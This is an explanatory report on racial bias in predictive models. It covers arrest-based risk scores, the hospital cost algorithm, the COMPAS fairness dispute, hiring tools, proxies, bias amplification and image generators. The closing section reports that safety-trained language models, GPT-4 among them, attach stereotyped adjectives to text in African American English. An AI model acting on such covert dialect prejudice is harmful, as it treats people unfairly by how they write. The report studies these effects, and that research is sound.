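As with the mislabelled tweets, testing the model on new records of the same kind would miss the error. If policing stays the same, police will again arrest 10 per cent of group A and 5 per cent of group B. If the classifier has no other information about individuals and uses a threshold of 7 per cent, it marks everyone in group A as high risk and nobody in group B, assigning one trait to a whole group as a stereotype does. An official who sees "high risk" beside the names of people in group A will probably take it as a fact about their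 conduct, and a year later the arrest figures will seem to confirm it.

The arrest records make group B look more law-abiding than it is. Of its 950 members with no arrest, 150 (16 per cent) committed an offence, compared with 100 of 900 (11 per cent) in group A.

The model in this example reproduces the link between group and arrest without amplifying it. Some researchers argued in 2026 that risk models can be more biased than their data, and police who patrol wherever scores are high can skew the next year's data further, but the harm here can occur without either effect.

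### Spending as a measure of sickness

Researchers seldom have both the recorded outcome and a good measure of the real one, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. The program uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care will cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent were automatically identified for the extra help.

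The program predicted the cost of care, as its designers had trained it to do. Among patients with the median score, care the next year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with medical records, they found that Black patients at the cutoff had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

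The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient's care cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to distance from care, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis, which is hard to explain if they simply needed less care.

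To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The widely quoted 46.5 per cent comes from this simulation, not from a retrained program.

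The researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, with the same inputs and method, and changed only the outcome each one was trained to predict. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model rated highest.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
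| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but it found fewer of the most expensive patients. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

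The better target is also a recorded outcome, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so the records may have missed more of their illnesses. If so, the true gap was wider than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The equivalent argument about criminal justice has been harder to settle because no laboratory test can reveal an undetected crime. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, partly from a questionnaire. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years and counts any score of 5 or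 more as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: higher-risk scores among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low-risk scores among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests among people with higher-risk scores | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, cited the measure in the last row. A higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race, a property called predictive parity. *Response to ProPublica*, on the website of Northpointe's successor, Equivant, objects that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the different rates of recidivism among Black and white defendants.

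According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a data-processing error that raised its figure for the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error also changes the predictive values, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### Why both sides could be right

Both sides' figures can be correct because no imperfect score can meet both standards when the groups' recorded rates differ. A score has predictive parity and equal false negative rates if, for example, it marks 60 per cent of the people whom police later arrest in each of two groups, and police later arrest 60 per cent of the people it marks in each group.

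| | Group with a 50% arrest rate | Group with a 40% arrest rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with a later arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, marked high risk | 300 | 240 |
| Everyone marked high risk | 500 | 400 |
| Wrongly marked | 200 | 160 |
| People with no later arrest | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 160/600 = 27% |

A designer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40 per cent by wrongly marking 240 of its 600 people with no later arrest. But then only 50 per cent of the people marked high-risk in that group (240 of 480) would have a later arrest, compared with 60 per cent in the other group, so the predictions would no longer satisfy predictive parity.

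Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the group's recorded rate of recidivism, and PPV is the share of people marked high risk who have a new arrest. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ. In the Broward data, p was 51 per cent for one group and 39 per cent for the other, so any threshold with predictive parity (equal PPV) had to produce unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

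Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that nobody has yet turned into a yes or no. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent go on to have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score. The average score in a group then equals its arrest rate p. Now suppose that people with no later arrest have the same average score x in both groups, and people with a later arrest have the same average score y. The group average combines the two:

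x(1 − p) + yp = p, and therefore x(1 − p) = (1 − y)p

If x and y are the same for both groups, this can hold for two different values of p only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction. Otherwise the groups must have equal arrest rates.

These proofs take the recorded rates as given. In the example of groups A and B, police catch half of A's offenders and a quarter of B's. If a score calibrated to arrests gives a person in each group a 10 per cent chance of arrest, the person in A has a 20 per cent chance of offending and the person in B has a 40 per cent chance. The hospital program had the same fault, because it was calibrated to spending and Black patients were sicker at the same score. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that neither calibration nor equal error rates prevents a classifier from preserving a bias already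 in the outcome. Northpointe's defence therefore holds for arrests, but it holds for crime only if arrests reflect crime equally well in both groups.

### The 2026 study of hiring tools

In June 2026, a post by the prediction market Polymarket drew new attention to a study of AI hiring tools (Sunil, 2026, *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring*). The study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model then labels each person "recommend" or "do not recommend".

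Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. US regulators use a four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The pooled figures pass, because 52.5 is 90 per cent of 58.3. However, the rule applies to each job separately, and a vendor's average can hide bias when different jobs favour different groups.

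Taken individually, 10.6 per cent of the jobs failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3 per cent for Asian applicants, counting only statistically significant gaps. Those jobs received 26 per cent of all applications from Black people and 15 per cent of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group in each of these jobs, about 40,800 more applications would have advanced. Fewer than half of the applicants had stated their race, and the researchers left out positions where too few had done so. They therefore expect their figures to understate the problem.

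Past hiring decisions could have produced these gaps. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The label therefore means resemblance to the employer's current staff, whom earlier managers chose. If those managers had favoured white applicants and game results differed somewhat between racial groups, the classifier could have learned that preference from the game results.

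Nobody has tested this explanation. Bommasani and colleagues had no information about how the vendor developed its models or how well applicants would have done the work. The vendor says it tries to remove bias from each model, and outside researchers it funded found constraints meant to do this in the seven models they inspected. The gaps could come from the employees chosen as examples, the games, the comparison group or differences relevant to the job, and researchers cannot separate these causes using the recommendations alone.

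Some accounts of the study go beyond its evidence. Sunil writes that the tool found ways to distinguish applicants' race, but a racial gap can arise whenever groups' average game results differ, even if the model never estimates race. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, which the researchers wrote themselves, says that such tools increase racial bias. The study can't show an increase because it didn't compare the tool's choices with those the same employers would have made without it.

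### Why deleting race fails

The hospital program excluded race and the hiring models used data from games, but inputs like these can still contain proxies for race, just as "Eastfield" was a proxy in the newspaper archive. Loftus and colleagues note that in many settings a person's address is enough to predict their race fairly accurately.

A single proxy can restore part of the gap. Suppose the earlier groups A and B, with arrest rates of 10 and 5 per cent, live in two postcodes of equal size. The first is 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B, and the second is the reverse. A model given only postcodes predicts an arrest rate of 9 per cent for the first and 6 per cent for the second. The average score is then 8.4 per cent for members of A and 6.6 per cent for members of B. The postcode has restored 1.8 points of the original 5-point gap, and each further proxy can restore more. Members of B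 who live in the first postcode also get the higher score, because A's arrest rate raises the prediction for everyone there.

Names carry the same kind of information, as Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment showed. Deleting names as well still leaves features that look like plain facts about conduct, such as previous offences. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) note that these can reflect earlier racial bias in policing. They describe a choice between removing nearly all the data and keeping biased data.

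Models can detect some proxies for race that people cannot see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and others trained models that identified patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans with high accuracy, although radiologists cannot normally see race in such images. The models could often still do this after the researchers had degraded the images. Deleting the race field from a patient's file therefore does not remove racial information from the scan, though this does not prove that a model trained to find a disease uses that information.

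Deletion has a further cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the hospital program only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race.

### When the recorded difference is real

Defenders of risk scores make the serious counterargument that groups may actually differ in risk, and that a model should reflect any real difference. ProPublica's own analysis found that Black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants in every COMPAS risk category. It also describes a 2016 study of about 34,000 federal offenders by Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found higher average risk scores among Black offenders and concluded that bias did not account for the difference. A judge who ignores a real difference in risk may release someone who goes on to hurt people.

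Health care shows even more clearly that assuming equal rates across groups can be harmful. Black patients in Obermeyer's data had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.2 for white patients. The program was flawed because it understated this difference. A designer who assumed equal need and forced the average scores to match would have directed help away from sicker people.

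The strength of the base-rate objection, that the groups actually reoffend at different rates, depends partly on how well arrests measure reoffending. In Broward County, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. If both groups reoffended equally often, police could have produced the whole gap by being about 1.3 times as likely to catch a Black reoffender as a white one. The arrest files cannot show whether they were. A measure of offending that does not rely on police records, such as a survey of victims, could narrow the possibilities. Arrests for serious violence probably depend less on where officers patrol than arrests for drug possession do, so the objection is likely to be stronger for violence.

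Even an accurate reoffending rate does not show what causes it. Kusner and Loftus explain that many causal models can fit the same data, so choosing between them takes experiments or outside knowledge. A group's higher rate could result from poverty, lack of work after prison, age or many other things that differ between groups. Somebody who concludes from the rate that members of the group are dangerous by nature is assuming a cause, and that assumption turns a statistic into a racial stereotype. A risk score shown alone makes this assumption easy because it does not explain the causes.

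Applying a group's rate to one person would remain a problem even if the data were better or the cause were known. Almost half of the Black defendants in Broward County had no new arrest, and COMPAS gave 45 per cent of those people a higher-risk score. Its risk categories correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of defendants 63.6 per cent of the time. Defenders of such scores can answer that every prediction about a person relies on other people's records. COMPAS scores depend heavily on age, for example. After adjustment for other factors, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score. Few people object to using age in principle. But everyone passes through youth, whereas a penalty attached to race, directly or through a proxy, falls on the same people all their lives. It also adds to any earlier discrimination that helped produce the rate.

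How much this matters depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova analyzes harm only in cases where it leads to a stricter penalty, and notes that some probation services use risk scores to decide who receives support. Detaining someone unnecessarily can make them lose their job, while an unneeded offer of support wastes some of a caseworker's time.

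## How a model can exaggerate the skew in its data

A classifier trained on arrest records can do harm by reproducing their patterns exactly. Bias amplification occurs when its outputs link a group to a label even more strongly than the records do.

### From shares to a directional measure

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure that later researchers built on. Their model labelled photographs with an activity and with the gender of the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated each gender's share of the pictures:

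share of women in cooking = cooking pictures with a woman / cooking pictures with a woman or a man

Women's share rose from 66 per cent in the training data to 84 per cent in the model's labels for new pictures, an increase of 18 percentage points. The researchers then averaged the change across 212 activities, tracking for each one the share of whichever gender appeared in more than half of its training pictures. That share rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities that had leaned more than 70 per cent towards one gender. Fewer than half of the activities became more skewed, but their increases were large enough to make the overall average positive.

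Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, showed that this measure can get the sign wrong when one group is much larger than the other. To adapt their example to news stories, suppose an archive has 90 stories about group A, of which 30 are crime stories, and 30 about group B, of which 20 are. Crime is twice as common in the stories about B, but A accounts for 30 of the 50 crime stories, so the measure treats A as the group tied to crime. A model that labels every story about B as crime and no story about A then scores −0.6, which looks like a large reduction in bias.

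The error occurs in real data too. One of the collections Zhao and colleagues used has about two and a half times as many men as women. Men appear in 56 per cent of its oven pictures, less than their share of the whole collection. The model predicted an even smaller share of men with ovens, and the measure recorded this as a fall in bias.

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement starts from each group and asks how often it receives each label:

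BiasAmp(A→T) = [1 / (|A| × |T|)] × sum over every group a and label t of [yΔ − (1 − y)Δ]

Δ = P(model gives label t, for group a) − P(data give label t, for group a)

y = 1 if P(a and t together) > P(a) × P(t), and 0 otherwise

|A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and labels, so the result is an average over all the pairs. Δ is the change in a group's rate. The term y records whether the group and the label occur together more often than chance would produce. If they do, a rise in the rate counts as amplification. If they don't, a fall does. A score of 0 means reproduction, and a negative score means that the model weakened the link. In the archive of 120 stories, B's rate rises from 67 to 100 per cent and A's falls from 33 to 0, so the score is 0.33.

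The direction of the arrow matters because some models also predict the group. In Zhao and colleagues' results, men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70 to 83 per cent because the model labelled too many of the people beside keyboards as men, even though it found keyboards in pictures of men less often than it should have. A separate score, T→A, measures this kind of error in predicting the group. A classifier that never predicts race can amplify racial bias only from A to T. *DPA* (2024) keeps this directional definition but uses an auxiliary model to estimate the link between group and label.

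### When the likelier answer always wins

The simplest cause of amplification requires no fault in training. Suppose 70 per cent of the stories about one group and 30 per cent of those about another carry the label "crime", and the model can detect only which group a story concerns. The scores that minimise cross-entropy are then 0.7 and 0.3, the same 40-point gap as in the labels.

With a threshold of 0.5, every story about the first group gets the label and no story about the second group does. The gap grows from 40 points to 100, and the directional score is 0.30. No other threshold would restore the 40-point gap, because with only two scores, any threshold either separates the groups completely or treats them alike.

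This rule is also the most accurate one available. It is right 70 per cent of the time, whereas a program that assigned labels at random in the recorded proportions would be right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A designer who optimises only for accuracy will therefore also amplify the skew.

Real stories contain more information than this, and the effect shrinks as the other words become more useful. The table assumes that the 70 and 30 per cent rates hold whether or not a story's wording determines its label.

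| Stories whose wording settles the label | Gap in the model's labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 points | 70% |
| Half | 70 points | 85% |
| All | 40 points | 100% |

This kind of amplification comes from cases where the other evidence is inconclusive, so group membership decides the model's prediction every time. A perfectly accurate model would not amplify the skew.

The choice of threshold can account for much of a published result. Zhao and colleagues' object-labelling model had an amplification score of 0.040 on its test pictures. Wang and Russakovsky noticed that it labelled 75.6 per cent of the pictures as showing a man, although only 71.2 per cent did. Without retraining the model, they moved the threshold until it predicted men at the rate found in the data, and the score fell to 0.001.

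Similar arithmetic applies to text generation. A program that writes with a language model picks each word using the model's probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. The adjustment raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives a stereotyped word a probability of 70 per cent after one group's name and 30 per cent after another's, and only one other word is possible in each case, the gap is 40 percentage points at a temperature of 1. With the same model and training data, the gap grows to 69 points at a temperature of 0.5, shrinks to 21 at 2, and approaches 100 as the temperature nears 0.

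### Many weak clues that lean one way

In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) defined amplification as predicting a class more often than it occurs, without reference to groups. They distinguished amplification that is needed for accuracy from amplification that isn't.

The first kind generalises the 70/30 example. If three quarters of cases belong to one class, and the two classes' features differ on average by only half a standard deviation, the most accurate possible classifier picks the more common class about 99 per cent of the time. Any rule that picked it less often would make more mistakes.

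The second kind arises from training. In one artificial dataset, the two classes were equally common and each had one strong clue, but 1,000 weak clues all pointed to the same class. An ideal classifier would have split its predictions evenly, but the trained one chose the favoured class about 74 per cent of the time. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights step by step, had given each weak clue slightly too much weight, and these small errors added up because they all favoured the same class. In similar artificial data, the excess shrank with more training examples.

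Leino and colleagues removed much of this excess by keeping only the most influential features. On a dataset of prostate measurements, the excess fell from 47 points to 10 and accuracy rose from 53 to 90 per cent. In a neural network that judged whether faces were "attractive", the excess fell from 7.7 points to 0.2 and accuracy improved slightly.

Many proxies for race, such as street names, schools and surnames, are weak clues. If most of the words typical of Eastfield lean slightly towards "crime" in a small archive, a model that overweights them could label ordinary Eastfield stories as crime. Leino and colleagues did not test for this, and their measure could miss it, because a model that gives too many crime labels to one group and too few to another can still predict the right total.

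### When group is easier to learn than the answer

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, set the skew themselves so that they could change one condition at a time. They took standard collections of small pictures, divided the categories at random into "yes" and "no", and inverted some of the pictures to create two artificial groups. A model could easily detect inversion, which had nothing to do with what a picture showed. In one version, they inverted 20 per cent of the "yes" pictures and 80 per cent of the "no" pictures. They scored the results with Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure.

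With no skew in the data, the models had nothing to amplify. With partial skew, the fully trained models consistently amplified it.

The timing suggests that the models amplified the skew because inversion was the easiest signal to learn and using it lowered the loss fastest. Early in training, amplification was heavy, and the models quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern but stayed poor on the exceptions. Later, they made more use of what the pictures showed, and amplification declined, though it rose slightly again near the end.

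Hall and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the roles, so that the models had to detect whether a picture was inverted and the picture's content defined the group. The models then weakened the skew early on instead of amplifying it. In another experiment, the researchers blended two pictures into each example, one to determine the label and the other to determine the group. The models weakened the skew when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture dominated.

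Models of medium capacity, meaning those that could fit moderately complex patterns, amplified the skew least. Small models amplified it more, probably because they could use only the easy signal. Very large models also did, perhaps because they could use the group to make their predictions more confident. The most accurate setting differed slightly from the one with the least amplification, so a developer may have to trade a little accuracy for less amplification. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Very small datasets also produced little amplification, apparently because the models had failed to learn the skew at all.

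The link with overconfidence was weaker. A model is overconfident if, for example, only 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 90 per cent confidence are right. Among larger models, overconfidence and amplification rose together, but among smaller ones amplification fell as overconfidence rose. Overconfidence can still matter to anyone who reads the scores directly. If a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1 where the recorded rates are 0.7 and 0.3, the gap has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 before anyone applies a threshold.

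Hall and colleagues' models amplified the skew in their data most when group membership was easier to recognize than the correct answer. This suggests looking for racial bias in tasks such as hiring, where a computer can read a first name or a dialect spelling far more easily than it can tell whether an applicant will do a job well. The experiments did not measure racial bias themselves, because they used two artificial groups and yes-or-no questions about pictures.

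### A theory about errors

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived formulas that predict when amplification will occur, but they meant something different by the word. They compared the gap in error between two groups under two arrangements, one in which each group has its own model and one in which both groups share a model:

amplification ratio = gap in error with a shared model / gap in error with separate models

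Suppose separate models have errors of 10 and 12, and a shared model has errors of 9 and 15. The gap grows from 2 to 6, so the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 means amplification, and a ratio below 1 means the shared model has narrowed the gap.

The formulas apply to ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, and to a simplified neural network. They show that a shared model can widen the gap even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlation between group and label. Having more features than training examples, training for too long or choosing the wrong penalty can each widen it. Some gaps remain no matter how many parameters the model has. The formulas' predictions matched the results of experiments on artificial data and on artificially coloured pictures of digits.

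The theory explains why a model may make worse predictions for one group, but not why it would tie that group to a trait. A shared model could double the gap in error even if its mistakes about the second group were flattering as often as insulting. The simplified network is also linear, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that amplification may work differently in ordinary networks.

### Tests on race

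Little of this research compared racial groups. Zhao and colleagues studied gender, as did Wang and Russakovsky in their image experiments, and the other studies used artificial groups or none. Leino and colleagues cite an exception, a 2017 study by Stock and Cissé of classifiers trained on ImageNet. Nearly equal numbers of pictures in the basketball category included Black people and white people. Yet 78 per cent of the pictures that the model labelled "basketball" included Black people and 44 per cent included white people. Of the basketball pictures that it failed to recognise, 90 per cent included white people and 20 per cent included Black people. This fits the definition of amplification, since the data had almost no skew and the outputs had a large one. However, it is a single category, and the researchers may have picked it because it was memorable.

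Wang and Russakovsky also applied their measure to COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, by comparing its ratings with their later records. Amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, although the false positive rates for Black and white defendants differed widely. They had expected low amplification because the tool's makers had calibrated it within each racial group.

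Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude that models like COMPAS amplify racial bias. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the crime-story classifier does, to predict which of about 60,800 COMPAS scores were high. A third of the scores rated the risk of reoffending, a third the risk of violence and a third the risk of missing a court date. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as everyone else to have a high-risk score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The gap for Hispanic people also widened.

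The main weakness of this comparison is that the model learned from COMPAS's own scores, not from arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai present the result as evidence that models worsen the bias in arrest data, but it shows only that an imitation of COMPAS can exaggerate the skew in COMPAS. That is compatible with the finding of Wang and Russakovsky, who compared COMPAS with what happened to the defendants afterwards.

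The threshold may have widened the gap, as in the 70/30 example. A plain logistic regression that has race among its inputs gives each group an average probability equal to its recorded rate in the training data. If the gap between groups is wider in the model's yes-or-no labels than in the recorded rates, the threshold widened it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do not report the gap in the underlying probabilities, which would settle the question. They also define high risk as a score of 6 or more in one place and 5 or more in another.

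Their headline claim is that the model contributes 20.58 per cent of the bias in the output and the dataset contributes the rest. But their calculation shows that the output is 20.58 per cent more biased than the dataset, which makes the model's share of the output's bias about 17 per cent.

An earlier mortgage study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, which the article summarises, fits the definition better. It used US applications from 2019, with lenders' actual approvals and refusals as labels. A common type of model increased the existing racial gap by over 13 per cent. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai infer from the two cases that most models used for decisions will be more biased than their data. Hall and colleagues' experiments count against such a general rule, because the same kind of model amplified or reduced a skew depending on how easily it could detect the group.

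*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) looked for amplification in a language model trained on hospital notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from real notes, inserted a patient's race and gender, and hid one word for the model to predict. Soetan then compared the probability the model gave to words such as "agitated" or "refused" for each kind of patient with the probability it gave for a white man, and checked whether each difference was in the same direction as the difference in the word's frequency in the notes. Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself.

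Amplification usually means strengthening a link already in the data, not reversing it. "Refused" appeared about twice as often in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients (15.4 and 7.8 times per 10,000 words). The model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for white men, so it reversed a link that could feed the stereotype of the uncooperative patient. The audit would have counted the model as faithfully reflecting the notes even if it had linked Black patients to "refused" five times as strongly as the notes did.

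More worryingly, the model gave "requested" and "agreed" lower probabilities for Black patients of both sexes, although the notes used these words at least as often for them. If the finding is sound, the model depicts Black patients as less active in their own care than the hospital's staff did.

The frequencies behind this result look unreliable because the samples seem to have been very small. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of about 4.17 per 10,000 words, and every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76, as would happen with samples of roughly 2,400 and 2,100 words. With samples that small, "agitated" would have appeared only once in the notes on Hispanic patients, and a second appearance would have changed the result from a contradiction to a match. The audit also lists only 17 of its 32 significant differences.

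Even if the counts are reliable, an association that appears in ClinicalBERT but not in the notes could have come from earlier training data rather than from the model itself. ClinicalBERT's developers started with BERT, which had already been trained on general text, and then trained it further on the notes.

### Image generators and the choice of baseline

Whether a model seems to exaggerate a skew also depends on what researchers compare its outputs with. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi et al., 2023) compared pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion with US employment statistics and reported that the generator exaggerated racial and gender imbalances in several occupations. That matters to people who see the pictures, but the pictures the model learned from may already have been more skewed than the workforce,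 so the comparison does not show that the model exaggerated its training data.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared gender bias in Stable Diffusion's images with gender bias in its training data. At first the model seemed to amplify the link between gender and occupation considerably. Most of the effect disappeared when they allowed for differences between the training captions, which often state a person's gender, and the test prompts, which did not.

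A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the training data contain 100 pictures of engineers, 30 of them women. The captions mention gender for 20 of the women, with phrases such as "female engineer", and for 10 of the men. Of the remaining 70 pictures, captioned simply "engineer", 10 show women, or 14 per cent. A generator that draws women 14 per cent of the time when asked for "an engineer" matches the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt, though it seems to have roughly halved women's share when compared with all 100 pictures.

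The same could happen with race. If captions mention race more often for Black engineers than for white ones, a larger share of engineers will be white in the pictures whose captions omit race than in the collection as a whole. Seshadri and colleagues' results do not show how much of the racial skew in generated pictures this would explain. Whatever the cause, someone who types "an engineer" and gets white men still sees skewed pictures.

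Wang and Russakovsky found how far the baseline can change the answer for a language model that fills in blanks. They measured how strongly it tied occupations to "he" or "she" and scored the same outputs against three baselines:

| Baseline | Amplification when predicting the pronoun |
|---|---|
| Both pronouns equally likely | 0.137 |
| How often words occur together in Wikipedia | 0.037 |
| US employment figures | −0.125 |

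The model amplified bias, barely amplified it or reduced it, depending on the comparison. Only the Wikipedia comparison uses text the model was trained on, and Wikipedia was only part of its training text.

### Whether the data or the model is at fault

Yann LeCun's remark that a system is biased when its data are biased is partly right, because amplification generally depends on some pattern already in the data. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when their data had no skew, and the extra bias in Leino and colleagues' artificial example depended on clues that nearly all leaned the same way. If a developer could remove every such pattern, the training procedure would probably add little bias.

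The amount of bias in a model's output depends on design choices as well as on the data. In the 70/30 example, the same archive and the same scores produce a gap of 40 points without a threshold and 100 points with one. Leino and colleagues reduced bias without losing accuracy by changing which features a trained model used. Controlled experiments can show whether a model exaggerates the bias in its data, which could not be determined from the 200 sentiment systems that Field and colleagues described.

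Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of neural network on photographs of celebrities to judge whether a person was young or had a big nose, and measured how far gender influenced the answers. They trained each type five times, changing only the random starting conditions. Accuracy hardly changed from run to run, but amplification varied so much that they could not tell which type of network was the most biased. Changing the proportions of the training pictures, such as the ratio of young women to older women, had a clear effect on amplification despite this variation.

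So the make-up of the data had the more dependable effect in that experiment, but chance in training also changed the result. If two models are each trained only once, a difference between them may be due to chance. Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 recent papers on fairness reported a fairness measure without a margin of error.

A model can add racial bias beyond what is in its data, because the arithmetic of thresholds works the same way for any groups. How much models add in practice is far less certain. The basketball result and the mortgage study point to real amplification, but the recidivism study measures an imitation of another tool, and the ClinicalBERT audit mostly counts reversals. COMPAS shows why developers should not treat zero amplification as the goal when the records are suspect, since a model that achieves it still passes on any bias in those records.

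## What safety training changes in language models and what it leaves

After pretraining, a language model continues a text in whatever way its training data makes likely, so it may well complete a racist sentence that someone has started. Developers train it further before they release it as a chatbot. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Safety training is the part of this further training meant to make answers acceptable.

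Safety training could reduce overt bias, which appears when a prompt names race, but leave covert bias, which appears when a prompt only signals race, for example through dialect. A rater who reads an insult about Black people will reject it. But if a chatbot suggests work as a cook to one person and work as an economist to another, and the two differ only in how they write, a rater who sees just one of the answers will find nothing offensive in it.

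### Testing a model with two dialects

Since about 1960, sociolinguists have used the matched-guise technique to study prejudices that people do not admit to. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge what each speaker is like. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the technique to language models. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and paired each with a translation into Standard American English, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". These pairs isolate the effect of dialect. The researchers also used unpaired tweets in the two dialects, which are closer to real use because people who write in different dialects often write about different things. Both sets gave similar results, so the researchers pooled them.

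They put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible next word. For the translated pairs, a word's association with AAE is

association(word) = average over all pairs of log [ P(word, after the AAE text) / P(word, after the standard text) ]

The prompts never mention race. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3 per cent after an AAE tweet and 0.2 per cent after its translation, that pair contributes log 1.5, or about 0.4. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

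The candidate words came from surveys, begun at Princeton in 1933, in which Americans chose adjectives to describe racial and ethnic groups. This let Hofmann and colleagues compare twelve versions of five models with survey respondents from four periods.

| Who or what gave the description | Five strongest adjectives |
|---|---|
| People surveyed in 1933, about African Americans | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
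| People surveyed in 2012, about African Americans | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, asked about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, given text in AAE | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

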